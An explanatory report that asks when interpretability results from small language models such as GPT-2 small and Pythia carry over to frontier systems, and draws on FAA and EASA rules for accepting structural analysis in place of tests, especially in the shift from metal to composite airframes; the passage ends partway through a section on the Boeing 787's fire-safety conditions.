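# Extrapolating Interpretability Methods from Small AI Models to Frontier Systems

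## Interpretability methods and the models they were checked on

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between the input and the answer. It is needed because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people design the procedure by which a model learns without choosing what it learns. It appeals to safety researchers because inspecting a model's internal workings might uncover a problem that its answers do not reveal. However, researchers developed most of the methods on models far smaller than the ones people now use, so anyone applying them to a new system has to decide how much to rely on the earlier results.

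### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Training sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which became the standard model for interpretability researchers to study, has 12 layers, and each activation contains 768 numbers.

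Each layer adds its output to the list it receives from the layer before. The activation after layer 5 is therefore the activation after layer 4 plus layer 5's output, and the activation near the end of the stack is a running total of everything the model has computed at that position. Barez and colleagues consider this additive structure one reason transformers are suited to analysis, because researchers can split the total into separate contributions.

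Most of those contributions come from attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. For example, when "John" comes up a second time, a head can carry forward the fact that the name has appeared before. Multilayer perceptrons work on one position at a time, transforming the information already there and often supplying stored facts.

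A circuit is a set of components that together produce a particular behavior. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, which GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John have gone to a store and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" 99.3% of the time. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each layer, and Wang and colleagues traced most of the behavior to 26 of them. Name-mover heads copy a name from the sentence into the prediction. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to turn the name-mover heads away from "John", so that they copy "Mary". Wang and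 colleagues tested whether the circuit could do the task as well as the whole model, and whether it included every relevant head and no irrelevant ones. The circuit failed the hardest of these tests, so the explanation is incomplete.

### What the tools do

Much of the evidence for that circuit came from ablation, which means switching a component off to see what the model can no longer do. Wang and colleagues found that setting a component's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on the component's usual level of output. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name the head was carrying but keeps the information that it was carrying a name. Even careful ablation can mislead. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name-mover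 heads, other heads that don't normally copy the name began to copy it. An investigator who saw that the model still gave the right answer might have wrongly concluded that the name-mover heads had never mattered.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. For example, to find out whether GPT-2 small registers a repeated name, a researcher could run several thousand sentences through it, half of which repeat a name, and save the activation at the last word of each. The probe multiplies every number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the sum separates the sentences with a repeated name from those without. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the information is present in the activations. Testing whether the model uses that information also requires intervening on the model.

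Steering is one such intervention. A researcher adds a steering vector, a list of numbers representing a direction, to the model's activations while it is running in order to change its behavior. One common way to find a direction for politeness is to average the activations over polite texts and subtract the average over rude ones. In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire asked the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 for 1024 times 2 while they strengthened a direction associated with division. At some strengths, the model divided instead of multiplying.

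Goodfire found the division direction with a sparse autoencoder. Single entries in an activation tend to respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher learns little by examining them one at a time. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, usually several times more numerous than the entries, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. This is written h ≈ Dz, where h is the activation, D holds the directions and z holds their strengths, nearly all of which are zero. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct h accurately while limiting how many directions are active at once. Researchers call the directions features and hope that each has one recognizable meaning. The features depend on the size of the dictionary. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a single "bank" feature splits in a larger dictionary into one for investment banks and one for river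 banks.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. The two are trained together, on the reasoning that if the activation can be rebuilt from an explanation, the explanation must have captured something of its content. When Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet to finish, the explanations mentioned "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model had written the word. The explanations can also be wrong. One referred to a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the explanations and tries to confirm them by other means. It has used the tool in safety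 checks of Claude before release.

### The size gap

GPT-2 small is tiny by 2026 standards, with published parameter counts ranging from 117 to 124 million. Interpretability research also relies heavily on the Pythia suite, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) built for studying how models change with training and scale. The suite comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

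These models remain in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) tested how well automated explanations fit the features of eight models, including GPT-2 and three Pythia models. The largest had about 9 billion parameters. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) used two "widely adopted" models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In a review of sparse autoencoders, Barez and colleagues write that researchers mainly validate their methods on models of 1 to 2 billion parameters before scaling up. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 small among its four test models but cautions that this model may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data.

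Researchers prefer small models partly because studying them takes less data, storage and engineering. A sparse autoencoder learns from saved activations, and Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that activations from tens of millions of tokens can be enough for smaller models. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Goodfire collected activations from 3 billion tokens at a single layer, which filled about 33 terabytes after compression. The company had to modify the software that runs the model to collect them overnight. By contrast, Goodfire notes, influential work that Anthropic published in 2023 used a model with one layer and 512 neurons.

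Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the largest models with openly published interpretability work, and on DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It steered both models with the features it found, which shows that the procedure runs at this size. The published results are mostly examples of features and steering, so they give less reason to trust any particular feature than a scored test would. Anthropic has gone further than most developers in studying its own commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2026; first published in 2024) describes sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explicitly to find out whether the method would work beyond small transformers. They found interpretable features, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how large the model is, because the company has not published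 its parameter count.

Most of today's frontier systems have no published parameter count, including the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best public figures come from developers that release their models' parameters for download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the documentation for a model released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives the same total for its successor. Both models, like the earlier *Kimi K2* (2025), use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters process any one token. The gap can therefore be measured in total parameters or in parameters used per token.

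| Model | Total parameters | Parameters active per token | Total compared with GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Pythia | 70 million | all | about half |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | all | 1 |
| Largest Pythia | 12 billion | all | about 100 times |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | about 8,000 times |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | about 23,000 times |
| Leading Claude, GPT and Gemini models | not published | not published | unknown |

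Kimi K3 has about 840 times as many active parameters as GPT-2 small, but only about nine times as many as the largest Pythia. It is not obvious whether active or total parameters matter more for interpretability. We also can't infer the size of the closed models from their performance. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just below the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but two models with similar scores can have very different numbers of parameters.

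### Size, architecture and training

The source model is the one on which researchers developed or checked a method, and the target model is the one on which someone now wants to use it. Size is the most visible difference between them, but they can also differ in architecture and training.

The models in the Pythia suite differ almost only in size. Biderman and colleagues trained all eight sizes on the same texts in the same order and kept the general design constant. The smallest model has 6 layers and activations of 512 numbers, and the largest has 36 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers. But a bigger model is not a uniform enlargement of a smaller one. For example, the model with 410 million parameters has 24 layers, while the one with 1 billion has only 16, each much wider.

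Kimi K3 differs in architecture from GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, each attention head that Wang and colleagues studied can draw on every earlier position in the text, and the model receives explicit information about each token's position. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 receives no such position information. It replaces standard attention in 69 of its 93 layers with a variant that needs less computation. It also adds weighted connections between layers, so the simple running total described above no longer fully describes how information passes between them. In the other 24 layers, its successor, K3.1 Pro, uses a learned component to select up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token, and attention ignores the rest at that step.

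Training can change while size and architecture stay fixed. Biderman and colleagues trained every model in the Pythia suite twice, once on a collection of texts and once on the same collection with near-duplicates removed. Commercial developers make much larger changes. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 that went through far more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks, across hundreds of fields of work. The company also replaced the attention in 24 layers, so a researcher who found a difference between K3 and K3.1 Pro could not safely attribute it to training alone. Target models usually differ in several ways at once, and every current frontier model differs from GPT-2 small in size, architecture and training.

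Suppose a probe gives accurate readings on a model of 8 billion parameters, or ablation reveals a circuit in GPT-2 small, and a developer has to decide whether a much larger system is safe to release. When is it justified to treat the earlier result as evidence about the larger system without a further test on it?

Aviation is a useful comparison because its regulators have long had to decide when a calculation may replace a physical test. They allow it only where the new structure resembles ones that engineers have already tested. When manufacturers began to build airframes from composites instead of metal, regulators also had to judge how much of the earlier evidence still applied.

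## When aviation accepts analysis in place of a test

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show the regulator that the structure is strong enough. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks or calculate what it would withstand. Under the current US *Airworthiness Standards* (eCFR, 14 CFR 25.307(a)), a manufacturer may use structural analysis only on the kind of structure "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". In other cases it has to run tests. A method that accurately predicted the strength of one wing therefore doesn't automatically qualify for a wing of a different design.

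The tests and calculations cover two levels of load. Limit load is the greatest load engineers expect in service. Ultimate load is limit load multiplied by a safety factor, normally 1.5. If the worst expected gust would put 100 tonnes of force on a wing, the wing has to withstand 100 tonnes without harmful permanent deformation and 150 tonnes for at least three seconds without failing. The manufacturer has to show this for every critical loading condition, which could include a gust, a sharp pull-up or a hard landing.

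The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the current wording in 2014. In *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards* (2014), it responded to a commenter who feared that a manufacturer could test a structure to 10% of limit load and claim to have complied. The FAA answered that tests normally have to reach ultimate load, but that it may accept a lower level when relevant earlier tests support the analysis. Another commenter wanted the rule to replace "reliable" with "dependable and conservative" and to explain when a model needs validation. The FAA kept "reliable" and left validation to an advisory circular.

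That circular, the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), is non-binding guidance that describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule. The FAA can still ask for more evidence if it concludes that the method would not satisfy the rule in a particular case. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has nearly the same rule and guidance, which it publishes alongside *CS 25.301 Loads*.

### Which calculations count as reliable

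The FAA considers it impractical in most cases to prove a structure by testing alone. A test to ultimate load often deforms the structure permanently, so engineers have to choose which conditions to apply to the few specimens they have and cover the rest by calculation. They sometimes combine several conditions in one test, each the worst for a different part of the structure.

Some calculations need little support. When force follows a well-defined path through a structure, standard engineering formulas give acceptable and often conservative results. The FAA considers these formulas reliable if the engineers using them understand their limits well.

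Engineers often analyze complex structures with finite element models, which divide a structure into many small connected pieces and calculate how they respond to load. The FAA considers such models of complex modern aircraft structures reliable only when full-scale tests, on the ground or in flight, have validated them. It applies the same condition to engineering formulas for complex structures. A full-scale test article need not be a complete airplane, but it must have the same dimensions as the design, so a test of a half-size wing would not be enough.

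A finite element model can solve its equations correctly and still misrepresent the structure, for example by treating a joint as stiffer than it is. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020) therefore separates verification, which checks the mathematics and the software, from validation, which compares the model with the real world. The document is a non-binding draft, and EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* still listed it as under review in December 2025. In it, EASA also warns that inexperienced analysts can easily produce results that only seem correct. Both agencies consider a manufacturer's own experience with a method, so a method that is reliable when one company uses it may need more support when another does.

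### When a test and its prediction disagree

If a test result doesn't match the analysis, the FAA expects the manufacturer to find out why, even if the structure survived ultimate load. Suppose a wing holds but bends much further than the model predicted. The wing has passed the test, but the manufacturer also relies on the model for the untested loading conditions, and those predictions may be wrong too. The investigation should cover the test specimen, the applied loads, the loads assumed in the calculation and the structural analysis itself. The manufacturer may then have to adjust the model, redesign a part or run more tests.

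When an airplane's calculated flight loads match the measurements poorly, EASA advises the manufacturer to look for the faulty part of the analysis instead of applying a blanket correction factor. For instance, an error that varies with Mach number suggests a problem in how the calculation corrects for Mach number. A blanket factor might make the calculation fit the existing measurements but leave the mistake in place for the next prediction.

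If a structure breaks before it reaches ultimate load, the manufacturer has to investigate the cause. Whether another test is needed depends on how well engineers understand the failure and whether the failed test can validate the analysis. Airbus faced this situation in February 2006, before the FAA issued its circular. According to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006), a wing of the A380 airliner withstood limit load but ruptured very near the end of the test to ultimate load. Aviation Week's *Other News* (2006) placed the rupture between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load, so the wing fell short of its target by at most about 3%.

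Noel Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's majority shareholder EADS, told reporters that the company would not repeat the test. Flight International quoted him as saying, "We have enough elements to prove that the wing is good," perhaps with some minor local reinforcement. The company had a commercial interest in delivering the airplane, so a regulator would want to see the evidence for this claim. But the FAA's guidance allows this kind of argument. Engineers need not repeat a failed test if they can explain the failure and the test data support a corrected analysis.

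### Three classes of structure

A manufacturer decides how much testing a structure needs by comparing it with structures already tested. The FAA asks manufacturers to place the structure in one of three classes, each of which typically has a different approach to certification.

| Class | Compared with tested designs | Typical approach |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different design concepts or materials, or behavior that existing analysis does not predict adequately | Analysis supported by new strength tests to limit and ultimate load |
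| Similar new | Similar or comparable design concepts and materials | Analysis validated by earlier tests, with limited additional testing |
| Derivative/similar | Nearly identical design concepts, stress levels and materials | Analysis supported by earlier tests |

Poor predictions are enough to class a familiar-looking structure as new. The manufacturer has to justify any claim that a structure is "similar new" or "derivative", so in effect a structure is classed as new by default.

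The FAA's fourth approach is to rely on tests alone, either because no reliable analysis exists or because the manufacturer prefers it. The tests then have to cover all the critical design loads. The tested specimen might still be stronger than the production parts. If no other structure could take over a part's flight loads when it fails, the manufacturer has to raise the test loads to allow for variation in the material. For metals, the FAA accepts a factor of 1.15 if the manufacturer has no more exact analysis. A metal part of this kind would then have to withstand 1.5 × 1.15, or about 1.73, times limit load.

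To justify a class other than new, the manufacturer considers how accurate or conservative its analysis is and compares the structure with tested ones on at least eight points. These include the external loads, such as bending and twisting, and the internal loads, which are the resulting stresses and strains inside the structure. Two wings can have the same external loads but different internal loads because they distribute the force differently among their parts. The manufacturer also compares design concepts, material properties, deflections and deformations, and considers what engineers learned from earlier tests and how high the test loads went. The last point on the FAA's list is the "extent of extrapolation from test stress levels", or how far the new stresses exceed those already tested.

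The FAA sets no numerical limit on extrapolation. Under EASA's guidance on flight loads, measurements in flight generally need not go above about 80% of limit load, provided that they cover a wide enough range of conditions to support an estimate for the rest. In its draft on modelling, EASA gives an example of another threshold, where a manufacturer would consider extra tests whenever the analysis predicts more than 80% of the maximum allowable strain. The two figures measure different things. EASA acknowledges that deciding whether a validated model still applies requires engineering judgment, and that manufacturers and the agency can disagree about it.

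Size can matter in its own right, although the FAA does not list it as a separate point. In its guidance on flight loads, EASA gives examples of new or significantly different design features, including a large change in an airplane's size and moving the engines from the wings to the fuselage. If a new airplane is similar in configuration and size to an approved one, calculations that draw on wind tunnel tests and earlier flight measurements may be enough.

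Besides a structure's resemblance to tested designs, the FAA considers what would happen to the airplane if the structure failed and whether heavy items in the cabin could break loose and injure people. It may also consider experience from airplanes already in service. Two structures that resemble tested designs equally closely may therefore need different amounts of testing.

### Thicker parts, different rib spacing and a new material

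Suppose a manufacturer wants to certify a heavier version of an existing airplane. The extra weight raises the loads, so engineers make some parts thicker and use larger fasteners, but the materials and overall geometry stay much the same. The FAA gives this as an example of a derivative structure, for which the original tests could be enough to support the revised analysis. A new test may not be necessary if the changes are relatively minor and engineers understand their effects well.

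The stress in a part under tension is the force divided by the area of its cross-section. If the force rises by 10% and engineers enlarge the cross-section by 10%, the stress stays the same, within the range that the original tests covered. Without the larger cross-section, the stress would rise by 10% and might exceed that range.

EASA is more cautious about weight increases. In its draft, it treats them as cases where part of the new use may lie outside the range in which tests validated the model, and where specific design features may need limited testing. It also asks manufacturers to consider the combined effect of successive minor changes. An airplane could go through five weight increases, each a small change from the previous version, and end up with a structure very different from the one engineers tested. The FAA's definitions partly guard against this because they require a derivative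 structure to be nearly identical to one on which the analysis was validated, not just to the latest approved version.

Now suppose the manufacturer keeps the same material but changes the spacing of the ribs, the crosswise parts that hold a wing's shape and support its skin. The ribs help keep the skin from buckling under compression, so the change can affect the wing's strength even if the wing looks the same from outside. If engineers treat a strip of skin and its stiffeners as a simple column, the load at which it buckles falls with the square of the distance between the ribs. Placing the ribs 20% further apart would lower that load by about 31%. The change can also alter how neighboring parts share the force.

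The FAA uses different rib spacing as an example of a similar new structure. The manufacturer may need to do more testing if the new spacing requires extensive changes to a finite element model that earlier tests validated. The software and general method are the same, but the earlier tests validated a model of a different arrangement. The amount of extra testing depends on how much has changed. The manufacturer might, for example, test a wing panel with the new spacing and rely on earlier results for parts the change doesn't affect.

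Finally, suppose the manufacturer keeps the shape of the wing and the spacing of its ribs but makes it from carbon fiber composite instead of aluminum. If engineers have tested only metal versions, the wing meets the FAA's definition of a new structure, because a significantly different material is enough. Engineers then typically support their analysis with new tests to limit and ultimate load, normally on major sections of the structure, full-scale components or a nearly complete airframe. Tests at limit load show whether the structure deforms acceptably and whether force spreads through it as the model predicts, while tests at ultimate load show whether it is strong enough. Engineers may also test joints and other details to check the strength values they used for the material.

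The model itself may also have to change. EASA gives the example of a manufacturer that has validated a simulation of birds striking a metal structure and wants to use it for a composite one. The simulation would probably have to model the start and spread of damage differently. Engineers would then have to verify the changed model, reassess its errors and uncertainties, and validate it with new test data.

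## What had to be shown again when airframes moved from metal to composites

A composite wing has to meet the same basic strength requirements as a metal one. The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-107B, *Composite Aircraft Structure* (2009), lists the regulations for composite airplanes, most of which apply whatever the material. EASA's *AMC 20-29 Composite Aircraft Structure* (2010) has the same technical content with small differences in wording. Both documents are non-binding, as is the guidance on metal structures.

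Engineers could also keep their method for calculating loads, although they had to enter the new wing's mass and stiffness because a wing that bends differently can experience different loads. They could keep the procedure for finite element analysis too. But they had to replace the strength values for aluminum, the rules for predicting how it fails and the assumptions about how damage affects it.

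The composites in airliners are typically layers of carbon or glass fiber held together by epoxy. Their strength depends on the direction of the fibers, and the layers can separate inside a part, which engineers call delamination. The FAA warns that it can be difficult to predict where, how and at what load a composite structure will fail. Engineers may easily predict how a thicker metal part would behave in a crash, but adding or removing a composite layer can change both how a part fails and how much energy it absorbs, so they may need new data.

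Manufacturers moved to composites gradually. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Status of FAA's Actions to Oversee the Safety of Composite Airplanes* (2011), Airbus introduced the A320 with an all-composite tail in 1988, and Boeing introduced the 777 with a composite tail in 1995. The Boeing 787, which the FAA and EASA certified in 2011, was the first large airliner made mostly of composites. Composites make up about half its weight, excluding the engines, and much of its fuselage and wings.

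### Why the old strength and damage data did not apply

When an airplane manufacturer buys aluminum sheet, the metal's strength is already largely set. With a composite, the manufacturer often finishes making the material while making the part, by stacking the layers and curing the resin. The FAA notes that the same composite can have very different mechanical properties depending on how a factory processes it. A composite's strength value therefore applies to the material as made by a particular process.

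The FAA expects manufacturers to make test specimens in nearly the same way as production parts, and to wait until the process is mature before deriving strength values from the tests. They also have to test batches or monitor production statistically to detect drift in the material's properties. A new supplier of an already approved part has to make trial parts, and inspectors may have to cut some of them up to look for flaws they could not find otherwise. Companies can share databases of strength values, but a new user has to test samples to show that its process produces equivalent material.

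Heat and moisture can also weaken composites. Above their glass transition temperature, composites start to lose strength and stiffness. For many composites, this happens at a lower temperature than a comparable loss in metal, and moisture absorbed from the air lowers that temperature further. A strength test of a metal wing in a dry hangar gives no information about this effect. There is no single worst case to test, because hot, wet conditions can be critical for one type of failure and cold, dry conditions for another.

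The FAA asks for tests at the extremes of temperature and moisture that a part could experience, unless existing data show that they have no significant effect. Manufacturers can age and moisten a full-scale structure before testing it, or they can measure the loss of strength on smaller specimens and raise the full-scale test load to compensate. If hot, damp specimens keep 90% of their strength, a wing that has to withstand 150 tonnes could be tested dry at room temperature under about 167 tonnes. This correction applies only to the property that engineers measured. Seneviratne, Tomblin and Kariyawasam (2021) report that environmental conditions affect composites' static strength (their strength under a single steady load) but have relatively little effect on fatigue, the gradual weakening caused by repeated loads.

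Composites can also hide damage. If a mechanic drops a heavy tool on a composite wing, the layers inside may separate while the surface shows only a faint mark. *Load-Life-Damage Hybrid Approach for Substantiation of Composite Aircraft Structures* (Seneviratne and Tomblin, 2022) points out that engineers have proven methods and databases for finding cracks in metal, predicting their growth and calculating the remaining strength. Composites have no equally well-established measure of damage severity. Inspectors traditionally judge impact damage by dent depth, but Seneviratne and Tomblin write that the relationship between dent and damage varies with the structure and is often misleading. According to the FAA, dents can also become shallower over time.

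Manufacturers therefore conduct impact surveys, in which they strike representative structures with blunt and sharp objects of various sizes. The aim is to find the impacts that do the most harm while leaving the least visible evidence. The strength that must remain depends on how soon someone would notice the damage:

| Damage | Strength the structure must keep |
|---|---|
| May never be found, including barely visible impact damage | Ultimate load, for the life of the airplane |
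| Found at a scheduled inspection | Above limit load |
| Obvious to ground staff within a few flights | Limit load or close to it |
| Caused by an event the crew knows about, such as a bird strike | Enough to finish the flight with limited maneuvers |
| Caused by an extreme event outside the design criteria, such as a severe collision with a service vehicle | No set level; staff must report the event and inspect the airplane before it flies again |

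Evidence that damage to a composite part won't grow is not enough to justify long gaps between inspections. A metal crack that grows slowly also weakens the structure slowly, so inspectors have time to find it while most of the strength remains. An impact can remove much of a composite part's strength at once. If the damage then stays the same size, the airplane could fly for a long time with little margin above limit load.

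Adhesive joints are even harder to check. Metal structures have them too, but experience with rivets and bolts is little help in assessing them. An adhesive can fill a joint without bonding chemically to the surfaces, for example if they were poorly prepared. Ordinary inspection can't detect the resulting weak bond, and in 2009 the FAA wrote that nobody had reliably demonstrated a suitable inspection technique at production scale. The common shear test, which slides the two surfaces past each other, doesn't reliably measure long-term durability either. The FAA considers tests that peel the surfaces apart more reliable.

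An FAA rule for small airplanes, which the agency normally applies to airliners too, gives manufacturers three options when the failure of a bonded joint could destroy the airplane. They can add design features that stop a separation from spreading too far, test every critical joint they produce to limit load, or use an inspection method that ensures each joint's strength. Design features protect against an occasional local defect but not against a faulty process that weakens the same joint throughout a fleet. A joint could also pass the load test when new and later weaken from moisture. So the FAA requires a qualified bonding process and strict quality control whichever option the manufacturer chooses.

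### Building up from small samples

In the building-block approach, engineers test a structure in stages, from small material samples up to major sections of the airplane. The FAA distinguishes five levels. Engineers check their analysis at each level before they rely on it at the next.

| Level | Examples | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon | Small, flat piece of laminate | Measure basic strength, its variation and the effects of moisture and temperature |
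| Element | Stiffener, piece of skin or standard joint | Test simple structural forms that occur in many designs |
| Detail | A particular joint or major access hole | Find how a specific design feature fails |
| Subcomponent | Wing panel or section of a spar | Check predicted strains and failures in an assembled structure, including with impact damage |
| Component | Complete wing, fuselage or tail fin | Check the analysis under combined loads |

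Most of the tests are done at the lowest level, where specimens are cheap enough to break in large numbers. Engineers need many tests because they design a part around a value that nearly all of the material will exceed, which they have to estimate from a sample. An A-basis value is a strength that engineers can be 95% confident at least 99% of the material would exceed. For a B-basis value, the confidence is the same but the proportion is at least 90%.

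Suppose engineers break 30 coupons and find an average strength of 600 megapascals, with a standard deviation of 30. If strengths follow a normal distribution, the B-basis value is about 547 megapascals and the A-basis value about 508. With only 10 coupons and the same average and spread, the B-basis value would fall to about 529, because a smaller sample leaves more doubt about the weakest material. The same definitions apply to metals, so engineers could keep their statistical method, but they had to collect new measurements. The FAA also expects composite structures that use B-basis values to have the same protection as conventional metal designs, where other parts can take over the load if one fails.

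Coupon tests cannot show how force moves through an assembled wing. A coupon pulled along its length experiences little force that would separate its layers, but stiffeners, holes and curved parts can create such forces in many places in a wing. Engineers use tests at the middle levels to check whether their model predicts local strains and failures correctly. At the top level, they test a few major components under combined loads and use the validated analysis for the remaining cases.

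If the predictions don't hold at the lower levels, the manufacturer cannot rely on the analysis in this way. It may have to repeat tests of the same design or raise the loads in the component test to allow for variation in the material. Even if the predictions do hold, the FAA normally expects component tests to ultimate load unless the manufacturer has experience with similar designs, materials and loads. That experience should include earlier component tests to ultimate load.

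### Scatter in fatigue tests

Fatigue lives vary more in composites than in metals, so a structure that survives one simulated lifetime gives weaker evidence that all the other copies will. In *Certification Testing Methodology for Composite Structure*, written for the US Navy and the FAA, Whitehead, Kan and colleagues (1986) aimed to make a composite structure that passed its fatigue test as reliable as a metal one.

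One solution is to test for longer. Seneviratne and Tomblin derive the number of lifetimes that an average specimen would have to survive, called the life factor, from a Weibull distribution, a standard statistical model of failure:

life factor = Γ(1 + 1/α) × (c / −ln R)^(1/α)

Here R is the desired reliability, Γ is the gamma function, and α is the shape parameter, which is smaller when lives vary more. c depends on the number of specimens and the desired confidence, and is about 3 for a single full-scale specimen at 95% confidence. In that case, showing 90% reliability would require a test of about 2.1 lifetimes for a structure with a shape parameter of 4, and about 13.6 lifetimes for one with a shape parameter of 1.25.

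Few manufacturers could afford to run a full-scale test for that long. They can instead multiply the loads by a load enhancement factor and run a shorter test, which *Load Enhancement Factor for Composite Test Spectra* (Abbott, 2006) describes as more economical. This works because a small increase in load can greatly shorten a composite's fatigue life. Seneviratne and Tomblin describe current practice as a factor of 1.15 for a test of 1.5 design lifetimes. For an airplane designed for 40,000 flights, the test would simulate 60,000 flights, and a gust load of 40 tonnes on the wing would become 46 tonnes. Metal parts in the same structure generally need separate consideration and additional tests.

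Manufacturers have sometimes used these factors without checking that they suit the new structure. According to the Joint Advanced Materials and Structures Center of Excellence, a research center supported by the FAA, most test programs adopted the 1986 conclusions regardless of design features, failure types or materials. Seneviratne and Tomblin found that newer composites often vary less. For one carbon-fiber material, a test of three lifetimes needed a factor of only 1.033, though part of the reduction comes from the longer test. The old factors probably made tests of such materials harsher than necessary. But the 1986 method did not explicitly account for damage or bonded joints, so a manufacturer could not assume that its factors were always high enough. Seneviratne and Tomblin recommend calculating new factors from the structure's own materials, layer arrangements and loads. The FAA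 likewise expects the factors to match the behavior that engineers observe in the building-block tests.

### Changing from one composite to another

A manufacturer that has certified a composite wing still needs new evidence if it changes the material or the way it makes the part. In an appendix to its 2009 circular, the FAA distinguishes between changes meant to reproduce the original material and changes that create a different one. The amount of testing required depends on the kind of change and on the part's importance to safety.

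| Change | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| A backing paper that doesn't affect the structure | Internal review, with no recertification |
| Same fiber and resin from a licensed supplier | Statistical comparison with the original, possibly only on coupons and elements |
| Small change to the curing cycle | In some cases, tests on generic specimens only |
| New type of tooling | Evaluation of the component itself, with extra inspection of the first parts |
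| Different fiber or resin | New strength values, a review of the failure models and tests of specific details or larger structures |

The FAA is particularly cautious about changes of fiber or resin. It advises against treating a change in one as smaller than a change in the other, because a composite's behavior can depend on how well the two adhere. In 2009 it also treated a new fiber made under license as an alternative material, even if the fiber was reputed to be an exact copy.

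Passing the original qualification tests is not enough for an alternative material. Those tests measure only the properties that engineers chose as useful for controlling the original material. A new material could match the original on all of them and still behave differently around a bolt hole or after an impact. The FAA suggests that the listed properties may be enough to show that one material can replace another for some metals. It considers the relationships between material, process and performance in composites too poorly understood for this, and asks for tests on increasingly complex specimens.

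A better material can also make an old test less useful. The FAA gives the example of second-generation carbon fibers, which can be more than 20% stronger in tension than the first generation. Suppose the old fiber averaged 100 units of strength and the manufacturer rejected any batch below 90. If the new fiber averages 120, a batch that measures 95 is probably defective but would still pass, so the manufacturer needs a higher threshold.

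### The Boeing 787 and the assumptions built into the rules

Regulators had never turned some of the evidence about metal into written requirements. They had seen how aluminum airplanes behaved in crashes and fires, considered the results acceptable and regulated only the parts that caused problems. When Boeing applied to certify the 787, the FAA had to decide what to require where the people who wrote the rules had assumed an aluminum airplane.

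The FAA issued special conditions, extra requirements for a design feature that the existing rules don't adequately cover. GAO counted 15 for the 787. Five concerned the composite fuselage and wings, covering crashes, fire in flight, fire after a crash, tire debris and lightning. Each was meant to preserve the level of safety that existing airplanes provided.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) on crashworthiness addressed a gap in the regulations, which had no overall standard for how an airliner's structure should behave when it hits the ground. The existing regulations covered seats and heavy cabin items, based partly on accidents and tests involving earlier airplanes. Those requirements assumed that the fuselage would crumple and absorb energy roughly as an aluminum one does. A composite fuselage might be stiffer, break differently or absorb less energy, which could subject passengers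 to greater forces even if their seats met the rules.

Boeing had to show that, in a crash at vertical speeds of up to 30 feet (about 9 meters) per second, the 787 would protect its occupants as well as earlier wide-body airliners of similar size. Seats and overhead bins had to stay in place, the forces on passengers had to remain acceptable, the cabin had to keep enough space for survival, and people had to be able to get out. The FAA chose this speed range because data from tests and accidents showed high survival rates up to that limit. Most of the data came from narrow-body airplanes, so choosing the range involved some extrapolation to a larger design.

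One member of the public suggested that the FAA crash-test the 787 itself by dropping a fuselage section from 14 feet, to produce an impact at about the right speed. The FAA replied that it was Boeing's job to demonstrate compliance. It also declined to prescribe a method, arguing that a combination of tests and analysis could yield more data than a single drop. Another commenter wanted a test that included forward speed. The FAA replied that deformation, mass and friction mainly determine what happens in that direction, and that the change of material did not significantly alter them. It therefore limited the new requirement to vertical impacts, in effect accepting the evidence from metal airframes for forward motion.

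Fire safety had also depended on assumptions about aluminum. The 1984 version of the FAA's circular, *Composite Aircraft Structure*, described a test in which engineers placed a burner so that its flame would penetrate an aluminum sheet in about five minutes. A new material passed if it lasted at least as long. But a wing's material affects fire safety in ways besides burn-through, and in a Federal Register (2007) notice on the 787's wings and fuel tanks, the FAA described what else aluminum had contributed.

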